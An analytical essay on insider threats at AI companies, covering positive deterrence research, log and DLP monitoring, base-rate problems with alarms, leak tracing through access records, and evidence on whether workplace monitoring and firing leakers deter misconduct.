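If grievances make insiders more dangerous, a company could try to reduce the threat by treating staff so that they have less reason to do harm. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon call this positive deterrence. Their main evidence comes from *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (Moore, Perl and colleagues, 2016).

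The team first rated three insiders from −2 to +2 on how engaged they were in their work, how connected they felt to their colleagues, and their perceived organisational support, which is how far they believed their employer valued them and cared about their welfare. Perceived support was negative in all three cases, engagement in two, and connectedness in only one. The low support scores are unsurprising, because the team had chosen these insiders for being disgruntled. It is more surprising that two of them got on fairly well with their colleagues throughout, which suggests that a friendly team isn't much of a safeguard.

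The team then surveyed organisations with insider-threat programmes. Twenty-three gave usable answers, each through one security, personnel or legal specialist. These specialists estimated how supported and fairly treated employees felt, and how often employees used computers to commit theft, sabotage and similar misconduct. The questions on support and fairness came from established questionnaires, but the team wrote the misconduct questions itself and had no chance to pilot them.

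Organisations with higher perceived support had less reported misconduct. Each extra point of support was associated with about one point less misconduct (slope −1.04, 95% confidence interval −2.71 to −0.41). The slope for fairness was −0.35 (interval −0.78 to −0.12). Neither interval includes zero, so both associations are statistically significant, but the interval for support is so wide that the true slope could be less than half the estimate or more than twice it.

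The data are also thin. Only 22% of respondents answered every question, and the team filled the gaps with statistical estimates. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the result can't be generalised to other organisations, because they recruited respondents through a professional network rather than at random. The team also didn't ask any employees how supported they felt. A specialist who had just dealt with an ugly theft might well have rated everything about the organisation more harshly, and that alone could produce a correlation.

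Even a perfect survey of this kind wouldn't show that supporting employees prevents theft. A theft could lead managers to impose harsh controls that make everyone feel less supported. Bad management could also cause both low support and theft by neglecting staff and security.

The report also includes a simulation in which improving employees' satisfaction halves the number of insider incidents over 20 years, from about six to three. Without the improvement, the simulated organisation has about 150 disgruntled employees at any time, and 0.2% of them attack each year, which gives six attacks over 20 years (150 × 0.002 × 20). The model assumes that only disgruntled employees attack, so reducing their number automatically reduces attacks. It leaves out people with other motives, such as Ding, who wanted to start a company.

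A later article, *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence*, cites the 2016 report for the claim that neglecting positive deterrence leads to more insider incidents, although the report left the question of causation to future research. The article also cites a 2021 survey in which insider-risk practitioners worried that heavy-handed controls would harm trust, productivity and retention. Their experience gives these concerns some weight, but the survey did not measure the number of thefts.

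More recent research hasn't filled the gap. *Factors Influencing Support for Insider Threat Behaviours* (Scott, Vasquez and Pina, 2025) surveyed 383 people to study whether job satisfaction and anger rumination (repeatedly dwelling on a grievance) predict support for harmful insider acts. But people who support such an act in a questionnaire may never commit one. The most helpful study would improve conditions in randomly chosen parts of an organisation and compare later breaches there with those in the other parts, but nobody seems to have done this. Serious thefts are so rare that the study would need an enormous number of employees or would have to count minor violations instead.

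Part of the case for positive deterrence is therefore that it costs little. Fair pay, honest feedback and a way to appeal against discipline are worth having even if they prevent no thefts. The article's most practical suggestion is to pair controls with protections, such as punishment for violations with a confidential grievance procedure. That might let a company raise p without raising g as much.

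### How much does resentment explain?

Resentment explains sabotage much better than it explains theft. Someone who wipes a company's servers usually gains little except revenge. In Band and colleagues' sample, 29 of the 30 saboteurs had been under significant stress before they attacked, compared with six of the nine spies. The other three spies were Montes, who spied for Cuba out of conviction, Leandro Aragoncillo, who was close to a former president of the Philippines and passed secrets to officials there, and a man named Hoffman, who sold proprietary information abroad for money. Band and colleagues suggest that the influence of the foreign recipients may have mattered more for these three. Nine spies are too few for the proportions to mean much, but these cases show that people can spy without having had trouble at work.

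The critical path's developers reply that they have rarely met an insider driven by greed or ideology who had not also become disgruntled at work. That may be true, but most people can find something to resent about an employer, and a thief has good reason to mention it after being caught. Complaints made before an arrest are better evidence. Brian Regan, an intelligence analyst who tried to sell secrets to Iraq, China and Libya, had often complained to colleagues and neighbours about his job and lack of recognition. He also had $116,000 of consumer debt. Nobody can say whether the debt or the resentment alone would have led him to try it.

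In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, who study nuclear security, warn organisations against assuming that serious insider problems happen only elsewhere, that background checks will solve them, or that colleagues will read warning signs correctly. In one of their examples, two bodyguards killed the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi in 1984. Both were Sikhs, and she had refused to remove Sikh guards after the army's assault on the Golden Temple, Sikhism's holiest site. A trusted person shouldn't be the only thing protecting something irreplaceable, but it would be wrong to distrust everyone who shares a suspect's background, since most such people are loyal and would resent it. Bunn and Sagan also advise organisations to take disgruntlement seriously, so they treat good management as one of several layers of protection.

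The inequality suggests that better treatment should do most to prevent sabotage, angry leaks and small thefts, and perhaps make some people harder to recruit. Under closer monitoring, the tempted employee in the first section broke the rules only because of a grievance, so removing the grievance would have stopped them. If a rival or a foreign government had made betrayal worth five times as much, they would have done it however they felt about the company. Better treatment would do much less to stop someone who has a buyer for a lab's training methods, and the most valuable secrets attract the highest offers.

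## How do AI companies watch their staff, and can watching identify the culprit?

Warning signs in someone's life rarely identify a thief, so companies also watch what employees do with files, accounts and rooms. AI companies say little about how. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the Financial Times it runs strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. Job advertisements are more informative because they list the tools applicants must know how to use. The Chinese business news site 虎嗅网 described several recent ones from OpenAI and Anthropic in *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026).

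### From access logs to room searches

An access log records which account did what and when, such as signing in, opening a file or copying a folder. Companies often collect logs from many systems in a searchable security information and event management (SIEM) system, so that an investigator can follow one account across email, code and documents. Theft and ordinary work can look the same in these logs, so someone has to read them and ask questions to tell the two apart.

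xAI's complaint against Xuechen Li describes a log review that worked without a tip. According to the complaint, as Bloomberg Law reports, Li copied trade secrets onto his own devices on 25 July 2025, and xAI discovered this on 11 August during a routine review of security software logs. That was two weeks after he resigned and eight days before his start date at OpenAI. If the complaint is accurate, xAI was far quicker than Google was with Linwei Ding, but the files had still left the company.

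A log also shows which account was used, but not who was using it. In 2026, researchers at Hacktron, a security startup, took over OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and used one to reach the company's internal code. Plumb (2026) reports in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* that they needed less than 72 hours, starting from a bug in OpenAI's public forum. They only proposed one harmless change to the code. If they had stolen something, the logs might have first pointed to an innocent employee.

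Data loss prevention (DLP) software checks outgoing emails, uploads and copies to external drives against rules, such as a ban on sending files marked confidential to a personal account. When a transfer breaks a rule, the software either blocks it or raises an alert. Blocking protects more, but a strict rule also interrupts legitimate work, and engineers who share code with outside partners would soon ask for exceptions.

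Other software, called user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA), uses weeks or months of logs to establish what is normal for each account, then gives a score or an alert when activity departs from that pattern. Unusual behaviour is often innocent. A researcher who changes projects may open thousands of unfamiliar files in a week, much like someone collecting documents before leaving.

AI agents probably make theft harder to detect. Plumb points out that coding agents can have broad, persistent access to a company's code, and an agent working through an employee's account can read more in an hour than the employee could in a month. Monitoring software that compares the account with its owner's old habits will raise constant alarms, but if it treats that much reading as normal, a theft will stand out less.

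Human investigators interpret the alerts. OpenAI's advertisement for a senior investigator mentions evidence from logs, forensic examination of devices, access records, public information and interviews. The investigator works with the personnel, legal and IT departments, and with the police if necessary. Anthropic's equivalent handles technical alerts, checks whether outsiders are targeting employees, and uses Claude to speed up investigations. A version of Anthropic's advertisement on the job board refresh.cv lists at least five years' experience of investigative interviews. Interviews can clarify ambiguous logs, but employees can also mislead investigators, as Ding did when he signed a statement for Google that he had deleted any confidential documents.

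To find recording devices, searchers look behind and inside a room's furniture and fittings, often with instruments that pick up radio signals or hidden electronics. According to the US Department of Justice, OpenAI staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper in a USB port on the back of a television, and its contents were encrypted. The discovery showed that someone had tried to record meetings there, but the company needed its cameras to find out who.

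### The people doing the watching

AI companies are hiring more people for this work. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, gives figures that Reuters compiled from Revelio Labs, a company that tracks workforce data:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | not given | 9 | 22 |

Ma describes these as people hired for counterintelligence functions, while 虎嗅网's wording could also mean advertised posts. Either way, the figures don't show how many people watch staff. The wider recruitment drive includes jobs that deal with threats from outside, such as that of the Anthropic engineer who tracks foreign hacking groups. Both companies have grown quickly, so some of the increase may reflect their size.

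The jobs have become more senior too. In early 2024 OpenAI advertised for an insider-risk investigator with at least three years' experience, at $140,000 to $275,000 a year. The recent advertisement requires at least eight years and a US government security clearance, and offers $230,400 to $500,000 plus shares. According to Constantin, Anthropic has hired people from US intelligence agencies to look for risks among its employees. One person told Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne, that an OpenAI executive had reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026.

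Security teams have less power over executives. A recruiter quoted by 虎嗅网 said that security teams have no veto and that executives do what they like. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that an executive befriended by a spy may already be too emotionally invested to listen to a security professional's concerns. Executives know a lab's plans, so a monitoring programme that covers only junior staff misses some of the most attractive targets for spies.

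### Why most alarms are false

Suppose again that five of a lab's 5,000 employees are malicious. This time the lab has an excellent detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. On average it flags 4.5 malicious employees and about 50 innocent ones (1% of 4,995). Only about 8% of the people it flags are malicious (4.5 ÷ 54.5).

That is far better than the figure of below 1% for the warning signs in the previous section, but the detector still flags 11 innocent people for each guilty one. For half of its alarms to be right, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, or one innocent employee in 1,110.

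An alarm that is right 8% of the time can still be useful, because it raises the chance that an employee is malicious from 0.1% to 8%, or about 80 times. An investigator can examine 55 people closely much more easily than 5,000. A manager who fired all 55 would remove four or five culprits and 50 honest employees.

This covers only one round of alarms. If the detector ran every week, and each innocent employee had a fresh 1% chance of setting it off, about 41% of them, or about 2,000 people, would do so at least once a year (1 − 0.99⁵²). In practice, the false alarms would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as system administrators, whose job involves opening other people's files. Most staff would then escape suspicion, but a few honest employees would be suspected permanently.

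The percentages are invented for illustration. AI companies don't seem to publish how often their alarms are right, and they would struggle to count the thieves they miss. A real detector could easily be worse than this one, because thefts are so rare that its designers have few examples to test it on.

### OpenAI's leak-tracing tool

In February 2026 the technology news outlet The Information reported that OpenAI had a tool for finding out who had leaked information to the press. Palazzolo's article, *To catch leakers, OpenAI security staff use a custom ChatGPT*, relied on one unnamed source.

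According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, when a news story about OpenAI's internal affairs appears, security staff give the text to a version of ChatGPT that can search company documents and employees' Slack and email messages. The tool finds files or channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them. Nobody has reported that OpenAI identified a leaker this way.

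One anonymous source is weak evidence, but the tool would not be hard to build. The Decoder notes that OpenAI engineers had recently presented an internal AI agent for data analysis, which had access to Slack messages and Google Docs and could be used for this purpose. Investigators could already search for a leaked phrase, but a language model can presumably also match a reporter's paraphrase to the original document, and do so for every story within minutes.

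A summary of Palazzolo's article says that the tool compares stories with access logs, while The Decoder refers to people who had access, which could include people who never opened the document. A company may allow 400 people to open a document that only 25 ever do. The log would list only those 25 and omit anyone who heard about the document from them. The tool may also miss a copy of the information, such as one in the notes of a large meeting. Its list would then leave out possible sources and throw more suspicion on the people it includes.

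A system that can search everyone's messages is also an attractive target. A dishonest investigator could use it to look for secrets or to check whether anyone suspected them, as Robert Hanssen did with the FBI's case files.

### How far access records narrow the search

Suppose that a news story draws on two documents, one open to 400 of a lab's 5,000 employees and the other to 300. If having access to one document makes no difference to the chance of having access to the other, the expected number of people with both is

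5,000 × (400 ÷ 5,000) × (300 ÷ 5,000) = 24

The company has narrowed its search from 5,000 people to the roughly 25 who had both documents. But if the leaker is one of 25 people and nothing else distinguishes them, each has a 4% chance of being the leaker.

Tighter access makes it much easier to narrow down suspects. If only 40 people could open one document and 30 the other, the number expected to have access to both by chance falls to 0.24. Usually nobody would, so anyone who did would deserve a close look.

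In a real company, access is rarely independent. People on the same project receive the same files, managers see the work of several teams, and administrators can open almost everything. The number of people with both documents can then be much larger:

| People with access to each document | How access is related | People with both |
|---|---|---|
| 400 and 300 | Independent | About 24 |
| 400 and 300 | Everyone with the second document also has the first | 300 |
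| 40 and 30 | Independent | About 0.24 |
| 40 and 30 | The same 20 administrators can open both, otherwise independent | About 20 |
| 40 and 30 | Everyone with the second document also has the first | 30 |

When one project team has both documents, the second doesn't help narrow the search. The administrators will be on the list after almost every leak, whether or not they were involved, and an investigator who didn't allow for this might mistake their repeated appearance for a pattern of leaking.

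Access can also overlap less than chance would suggest if the documents belong to two projects that share few staff. The handful of people with access to both projects' documents stand out, but they may have it because their job is to connect the projects.

Leaks are hard to trace when many employees have access to the material. Besides its shared code repository, OpenAI used to keep much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, according to AsiaOne. If a story drew on details from either, most of the engineers might be possible sources. OpenAI says it has since restricted access to sensitive work, which should make leaks rarer and easier to trace.

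The calculation also assumes that one person supplied both documents, but reporters often combine several sources. If two employees each described one document, perhaps neither had access to both, and anyone who did may be innocent. If 40 people can read the first document and 30 can read the second, and access to each is independent, there is about a 21% chance that at least one person has both by coincidence. A company that found only one person with access to both could easily think it had found the leaker.

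The source of a leak may also be someone outside the company. 虎嗅网 reported that Cathedral, a security company in Anthropic's programme for finding vulnerabilities, got into outside software that Anthropic used for personnel, customer and IT records. Its AI agent reached meeting notes, salaries and Slack messages about Anthropic's most advanced models in less than 12 hours. Anthropic said that this involved a limited set of systems and no model weights or code. If a hostile group had done the same and passed the messages to a reporter, every employee on a list of those with access would have been innocent.

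Watching is therefore better at identifying someone who copies a thousand files than someone who tells a reporter about one document. The company has a record of the copying, but it usually has a record only of who could have told the reporter.

### What a second piece of evidence adds

A wrongly accused employee can lose their job, valuable shares and, if they are a researcher on a work visa, the right to stay in the country. The company may face a lawsuit, lose a researcher to a rival and give the real culprit more time.

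How sure a company should be depends on what it plans to do. Let G be what it gains by acting against a guilty person, and C what it loses by acting against an innocent one. Acting is worthwhile for the company if the probability of guilt is above

C ÷ (C + G)

If a wrong dismissal hurts the company three times as much as a correct one helps it, the company should be at least 75% sure before it dismisses anyone. If the burden of discreetly checking someone's logs is only a twentieth of the benefit when that person is guilty, a 5% chance of guilt is enough to justify the check. The detector's 8% therefore justifies a check but not a dismissal. These thresholds are based only on the company's interests, and fairness to the employee is a reason to set them higher.

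A second piece of evidence can close much of that gap. Suppose the lab runs a separate check on the 54.5 people the detector flagged, and this check also catches 90% of the guilty and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent. On average, it would flag about four guilty people and 0.5 innocent people, so a person flagged twice would have about an 89% chance of being guilty.

This works only if the two checks make their mistakes independently. A DLP alert and a UEBA alert about the same large download are closer to one piece of evidence counted twice, because an innocent reason for the download would explain both. If the second check repeated all of the first one's mistakes, the chance of guilt would stay at about 8%.

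Weak evidence can also look stronger once investigators have a suspect. Suppose that the leaker and 24 innocent colleagues all had the two documents, and that one employee in ten knows a journalist, including two or three of the innocent colleagues. If investigators learned that a suspect knows a journalist, the probability of that suspect's guilt would rise from 4% to about 29%, even if the leaker was certain to know one. An investigator who looked into only one of the 25 might find the connection damning.

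The allegations against Abdulrahman Alfozan are a better example of how several pieces of evidence can combine to make a stronger case. The footage of him near the conference room and his alleged questions about meeting rooms prove little, because many employees presumably walk past the room and ask such questions. The second recorder, which security staff allegedly found in his bag, is much stronger evidence. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) reports that the complaint also cites chatbot prompts about building such a device. An innocent reason for walking past the room would not explain the recorder or the prompts. His lawyers may still have an explanation, and no court has tested the evidence.

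## Does monitoring reduce misconduct or provoke it?

Most research on whether monitoring prevents misconduct, rather than just detecting it, comes from restaurants, call centres and experiments with students. Some researchers found that monitored employees steal less, while others found that they break more rules.

### Theft in 392 restaurants

The best evidence that monitoring works comes from American restaurant chains. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) studied 392 restaurants from five chains before and after they adopted software that detects theft by waiters. In the most common scam, a customer pays for a drink, and the waiter then moves it from that customer's bill to the bill of another table that ordered the same thing and pockets the difference. The software, Restaurant Guard, searched sales records for such patterns and sent managers a weekly report naming the waiters.

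The supplier's team installed the software in one restaurant after another, in an order that had little to do with how much theft each had. Pierce and colleagues could therefore compare restaurants that already had the software with those still waiting for it. The supplier also ran the software on old sales records, which revealed earlier thefts to the researchers but not to the managers.

After installation, identifiable theft fell by about $24 a week per restaurant, or 22%. The drop grew from $7 in the first month to $48 in the third, although not every restaurant had three months of data. Revenue rose by $2,975 a week, or about 7%.

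Revenue rose by more than 100 times the measured fall in theft. Waiters who could no longer steal may have worked harder for tips, and average tips rose slightly, by 0.3 percentage points. The software may also have stopped a lot of theft that it couldn't detect, since it reported only cases too blatant for the waiter to deny. Drink sales rose by 10.5%, which fits both explanations, because drinks were the main thing waiters stole and waiters who want bigger tips also sell more drinks.

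Managers achieved this with very little punishment. Most were reluctant to fire the waiters named in the reports, because training replacements is expensive and they would have had to replace a large share of their staff. Some also feared that accusations would cause resentment. Most told staff about the software in informal conversations or a general announcement. The published version of *Cleaning House* attributes the improvement mainly to workers changing their behaviour, not to turnover, though waiters who had stolen before did become more likely to quit, apparently by choice.

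Pierce and colleagues tested their method by giving the restaurants fake installation dates, 60 times for each outcome. At most one or two of the 60 produced a statistically significant effect, no more than expected by chance. The method's remaining weakness is that it partly compares newly monitored restaurants with ones that already had the software. This usually makes the estimate too small when an effect grows over time, as this one seems to have done.

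The study also can't count scams the software doesn't recognise, so some waiters may have switched to those. Pierce and colleagues cite two studies in which people turned to other forms of corruption when monitoring blocked one, and a third in which monitoring teachers' attendance had no such side effect. An AI lab employee who knows the company tracks downloads could photograph the screen instead.

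### Fewer checks at a call centre

Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) ran a field experiment at a company whose callers asked the public for donations. Callers earned more when they obtained more pledges, so they had a reason to invent some. The company phoned donors back to check. For the experiment, it varied how many of the false pledges it reported to the callers, so that some callers thought the checks had become rarer.

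Many of these callers invented more pledges, as deterrence theory predicts. A substantial share didn't, although they too could now cheat with less risk. Employees who felt that the company treated them well in general were less inclined to cheat.

The experiment is better evidence for treating staff well than Moore and colleagues' survey, because it measured actual cheating. But it didn't vary how well the company treated people, so the explanation may be that honest people think better of their employers.

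### When watching people makes them cheat

Thiel, Bonner and colleagues found the opposite effect in *Stripped of Agency*. According to Advisory Board's *Why intensive employee monitoring can actually backfire* (2022), the first of their two studies surveyed about 100 American employees and found that those who were monitored admitted to more rule-breaking, such as taking unapproved breaks, working slowly on purpose and stealing office equipment. The survey can't show that monitoring caused the rule-breaking, because a company with a theft problem has more reason to install cameras.

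The second study was an experiment in which researchers gave 200 other employees a series of tasks and a chance to cheat, and told half of them they would be under surveillance. Mellor (2022) reports in *Monitoring your employees at work may actually make them slack off* that those who expected surveillance were more likely to cheat.

Thiel and colleagues think monitoring weakens employees' sense of responsibility for their actions. An employee who normally avoids stealing because it is wrong may come to see honesty as the company's job to enforce. In an interview with the business news site BRINK, Thiel linked the rule-breaking to employees' loss of agency. His definition of "deviance" covers theft and sabotage but also arriving late and not working very hard.

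An experiment with 100 people in each group can detect only large effects. If, for example, 20% of the unmonitored group cheated, about 32% of the monitored group would have to cheat for the difference to be statistically significant. Small studies that find a significant effect therefore tend to overestimate its size.

Participants in Thiel's experiment also presumably had no job with the researchers to lose, so S in the inequality from the first section, the penalty for getting caught, was close to zero. If S is zero, raising p, the perceived chance of getting caught, can't deter anyone, but it can still annoy them. The waiters in the restaurant study, however, could lose their jobs. Both studies could therefore be right, because surveillance may deter people who face consequences if caught and provoke those who face almost none.

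Falk and Kosfeld's *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006) also suggests that weak control is the worst kind. In their experiment, an "agent" received 120 points and decided how many to give to a "principal". Each point given cost the agent one and earned the principal two. The principal could either trust the agent or impose a minimum beforehand. Most agents gave less when the principal imposed one:

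| Minimum the principal could impose | Average given without it | Average given with it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 points | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 points | 26.7 | 25.4 |

The 5-point minimum offended agents but required almost nothing from them, and the average gift fell by half. The 20-point minimum presumably offended them too, but it required nearly as much as they would have given freely. Most agents who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom. The loyal employee in the first section's table reacted in much the same way to a little extra monitoring.

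Later experiments weakened this result. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the 5-point and 10-point versions four times, with 476 students, and found that control still led some people to give less, but that this effect was usually too small to cancel the benefits of control. The share of people who react badly to control also varies between countries. And a minimum gift is more like software that blocks an upload than surveillance software that watches the person uploading.

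A case from airport security shows how monitoring can provoke staff. Boston University's *I spy with my camera eye* describes how the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) installed cameras after receiving more than 7,000 complaints in 2009 from passengers whose property had vanished during screening. Michel Anteby and Curtis Chan, who study organisations, found that screeners felt constantly watched but thought that managers noticed only their mistakes. Many went out of their way to stay out of sight. Managers found this suspicious and took it as a reason to watch them more closely. The screeners' reaction is little evidence of whether the cameras reduced theft, because cameras can stop thieves even if they make honest staff miserable.

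### What happens on average

Carroll (2006) pooled the results of earlier studies in a meta-analysis to estimate an average effect, and concluded that more electronic monitoring goes with better performance. *The Invisible Eye* (Bhave, 2014) found a similar pattern in call centres, where employees who were assessed more often handled calls better.

Two larger meta-analyses from 2022 found no such benefit. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*, by Siegel, König and Lazar, combined 70 samples and measured each relationship as a correlation, which is 0 if monitoring and the outcome are unrelated and 1 or −1 if they move together perfectly.

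| Outcome | Average correlation with monitoring |
|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 |
| Stress | 0.11 |
| Performance | −0.01 |
| Counterproductive work behaviour | 0.09 |

Counterproductive work behaviour means acts that harm the employer or colleagues, from long breaks to theft. Its correlation with monitoring, 0.09, is small. If an employer monitored half its workers, the average monitored worker would misbehave more than about 57% of the unmonitored ones, compared with 50% if there were no correlation.

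The other meta-analysis first appeared as a working paper, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020). The final version, published in 2022, covers 94 samples and more than 23,000 workers. It found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, and higher stress among monitored workers whatever the kind of monitoring.

Carroll and Bhave may have found better results because monitoring in call centres often comes with feedback. A supervisor who listens to a call can tell the employee how to handle the next one better, but an employee learns nothing from a security log that nobody discusses with them. An average effect across both kinds of monitoring may therefore not describe either kind well.

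The association with misconduct is also too weak to outweigh the restaurant study. Much of the research on counterproductive behaviour relies on what workers admit in questionnaires, and some of the correlation probably exists because employers with more misconduct monitor more. Pierce and colleagues used sales records to see what changed after each installation. Still, the meta-analyses make it hard to believe that monitoring generally makes people more honest. Restaurant Guard probably worked as well as it did because of how the restaurants used it.

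### When employees accept monitoring

Employees seem to mind monitoring less when they know what it is for. Ravid and colleagues found that monitoring without an explicit purpose wasn't associated with any gain in performance. In *An expanded view on electronic monitoring*, Siegel, König and Jörg distinguish monitoring meant to develop employees' skills from monitoring meant to control them, and advice to managers generally favours development. A lab's security team can't honestly follow that advice, because its logs exist to deter and catch people. But the team can point to a purpose that employees share, which is protecting them from false suspicion. A good log could help clear the owner of a hijacked account, like those that Hacktron took over at OpenAI, by showing that someone else was using the account from another device.

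A good reason doesn't make every kind of monitoring acceptable, though. Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance* describes a 2017 study by Holt, Lang and Sutton, in which potential applicants considered companies with heavy monitoring less ethical and were less likely to accept a job there. Giving the most common justifications for heavy monitoring didn't make the company seem more ethical. A lab that wants staff to accept monitoring therefore has to do less of it and explain it better.

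An AI company could start by monitoring its data instead of its people. Restaurant Guard examined bills, whereas the TSA's cameras filmed staff at work. A lab can record every attempt to copy the model weights without recording researchers' messages to their friends. Ravid and colleagues found that workers had better attitudes towards less invasive monitoring, which is consistent with this contrast, but restaurants and airports differ in too many other ways for the two cases to prove that the type of monitoring made the difference. Monitoring data is also harder when the secret is a training method, because employees discuss methods in meetings and messages, and the company would have to monitor those conversations.

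Ravid and colleagues also found that employees had better attitudes where monitoring was more transparent. But security staff have a reason to keep some details secret, because a thief who knows that copying 500 files triggers an alarm will copy 499. In the restaurants, waiters knew about the software, but the supplier kept its detection rules secret. Deterrence needs at least this much openness, since p is the employee's own estimate of the chance of getting caught. For example, unless OpenAI had told its staff about the tool that reportedly traces leaks, the tool couldn't have deterred anyone until the press wrote about it.

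Employees also care about procedural justice, meaning how fair they think the process behind a decision is, whatever its outcome. Advisory Board reports that fair treatment protected employees from the effect Thiel and colleagues found, as those who felt fairly treated were less likely to lose their sense of responsibility when monitored. Together with the call-centre experiment, this suggests that an employer that treats its staff badly most needs checks, because its staff will exploit any gap in them, but those staff will also react worst to being watched. Such an employer should probably improve how it treats people before it buys more monitoring software.

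A fair process lets people see the evidence and respond to it. Field studies found that police officers with access to their own camera footage could use it to explain their perspective and correct other people's assumptions. A lab could likewise ask a researcher about an unusual download before telling their manager. Asking would occasionally warn a thief, so the lab should first preserve the logs and stop any further copying.

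Accuracy matters for fairness too. Restaurant Guard's designers accepted that it would miss most thefts, because accusing an innocent waiter was so damaging. The hypothetical detector in the previous section flagged 11 innocent employees for every guilty one. Staff who see investigators repeatedly question honest colleagues will probably stop thinking the process is fair, even if the investigators are polite.

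### Restaurants and AI labs

None of these studies involved anyone working for a foreign state, as far as we know, or anyone with a secret worth hundreds of millions of dollars. So many waiters stole that their managers couldn't fire them all. A weekly report worked well enough because each theft was small and a waiter who learned about the software could stop. The theft that a lab fears most may happen only once, and a weekly report would come after the thief already had the file.

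The restaurants also benefited when dishonest waiters quit, because those waiters could no longer steal from the till. A researcher who quits because of monitoring may join a rival and can lawfully use their skills there. Frontier labs compete hard for researchers, who can find equally well-paid work more easily than most waiters can. If intrusive monitoring made an extra 1% of a lab's 5,000 employees leave in a year, the lab would lose 50 more people. That loss might be worth accepting to protect the weights, but it makes much less sense as a way to protect training methods, because the people leaving know them.

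Other differences favour monitoring. An AI researcher caught stealing can lose valuable shares and go to prison, whereas most of the restaurant managers didn't fire the waiters they caught. If people respond to p × S, raising p should deter more when S is this large. Researchers may also accept controls that would offend other workers, since they know what the weights are worth and who wants them, and some will have worked under stricter rules in government or defence.

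However, very little resentment would cancel this benefit. Suppose again that five of the lab's 5,000 employees are going to steal something important. If monitoring reduced theft by 22%, as it did in the restaurants, it would prevent about one of the five thefts. But if it also made one in every 4,500 loyal employees resentful enough to steal, it would cause about one theft, and the lab would gain nothing. A study of 200 people, or even 20,000, could not reliably detect an effect that small. The experiments can therefore show whether monitoring tends to annoy people, but not whether it would provoke as many thefts as it prevents.

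This is a reason to doubt any claim that a particular monitoring programme has made a lab safer because staff now know they are being watched. Monitoring can still be useful, because logs can help investigators identify a thief even if they deter nobody, and software can block a transfer whether the employee is resentful or contented.

The findings on minor misconduct probably apply more directly to AI labs. A researcher who finds the monitored laptop slow and insulting may move some work to a personal one, or share a password to avoid a tedious access request. Neither is theft. Similar rule-breaking in a restaurant might lose the owner a few drinks, but at a lab the personal laptop could give an outside attacker an easy way in. RAND blames careless employees for a large portion of insider risk, so even a small rise in this kind of rule-breaking could matter more than one would expect from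 the average correlation of 0.09.

Dhaliwal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Chronic monitoring for wrongdoing as a signal of immoral character*, found that people often consider a punishment less moral when the person imposing it has been constantly on the lookout for wrongdoing. If employees judge companies the same way, a lab that catches a leaker by searching everyone's messages may get less support for the dismissal than one that acts on a colleague's complaint, even if the leaker did the same thing.

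## Does firing leakers stop the next leak?

Firing a leaker ends that person's access to new secrets and warns everyone else. Ending their access helps even if nobody heeds the warning, although they can still give reporters useful information until what they know goes out of date. The warning matters more because it could deter thousands of other employees, including any leakers the company hasn't caught.

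### Certainty, severity and speed

Criminologists divide the threat of punishment into three parts. Certainty is how likely people think they are to be punished, severity is how bad they expect the punishment to be, and speed, or celerity, is how soon they expect it. The first two are p and S in the first section's inequality. Speed affects how much S counts today, so a researcher who plans to leave next spring won't worry much about an investigation that ends next summer.

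In the inequality, doubling p deters as much as doubling S. But a lab can do little to raise S, because employees already know that leaking could get them fired and lose them their unvested shares, which is close to the worst an employer can do without going to court. Firing a leaker therefore deters others mainly by raising p, since it suggests that the lab can find leakers.

To deter the next leak, the company has to fire the actual leakers. In the earlier example, access records narrowed the search to 25 people. If the company fired one of them at random, the leaker would run only a 4% risk. With S at 100, as in the first section, p × S would be 4, too little to stop the tempted employee, whose b + g was 10. The threat wouldn't deter an employee at all if they expected a colleague to leak the story anyway, because they would run the same 4% risk whether or not they talked.

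### Research on security rules at work

Researchers have mostly studied deterrence at work by asking employees about security rules. *User Awareness of Security Countermeasures and Its Impact on Information Systems Misuse* (D'Arcy, Hovav and Galletta, 2009) found that the severity of punishment did more than its certainty to reduce misuse of computer systems. It also found that awareness of the rules, security training and computer monitoring deterred misuse, and that the effect of punishment varied with people's moral standards. However, the study measured what 269 people in the United States said they would do in hypothetical situations.

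*A Meta-Analysis of Deterrence Theory in Information Security Policy Compliance Research* (Trang and Brendel, 2019) pooled 35 studies with 10,547 participants. It separated formal punishment by the employer from informal punishment, such as losing colleagues' respect.

| Part of deterrence | Studies | Average correlation with following the rules | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty, formal | 33 | 0.33 | 0.28 to 0.39 |
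| Severity, formal | 28 | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 |
| Certainty, informal | 4 | 0.31 | 0.17 to 0.45 |
| Severity, informal | 4 | 0.23 | 0.09 to 0.36 |
| Speed | 4 | 0.22 | 0.13 to 0.31 |

The certainty of punishment has a slightly higher correlation with following the rules than its severity does, but the intervals overlap, so it's unclear from these studies which matters more. Even certainty accounts for only about 11% of the variation in how well people follow the rules (0.33²). Speed has the lowest correlation, though that estimate is based on four studies.

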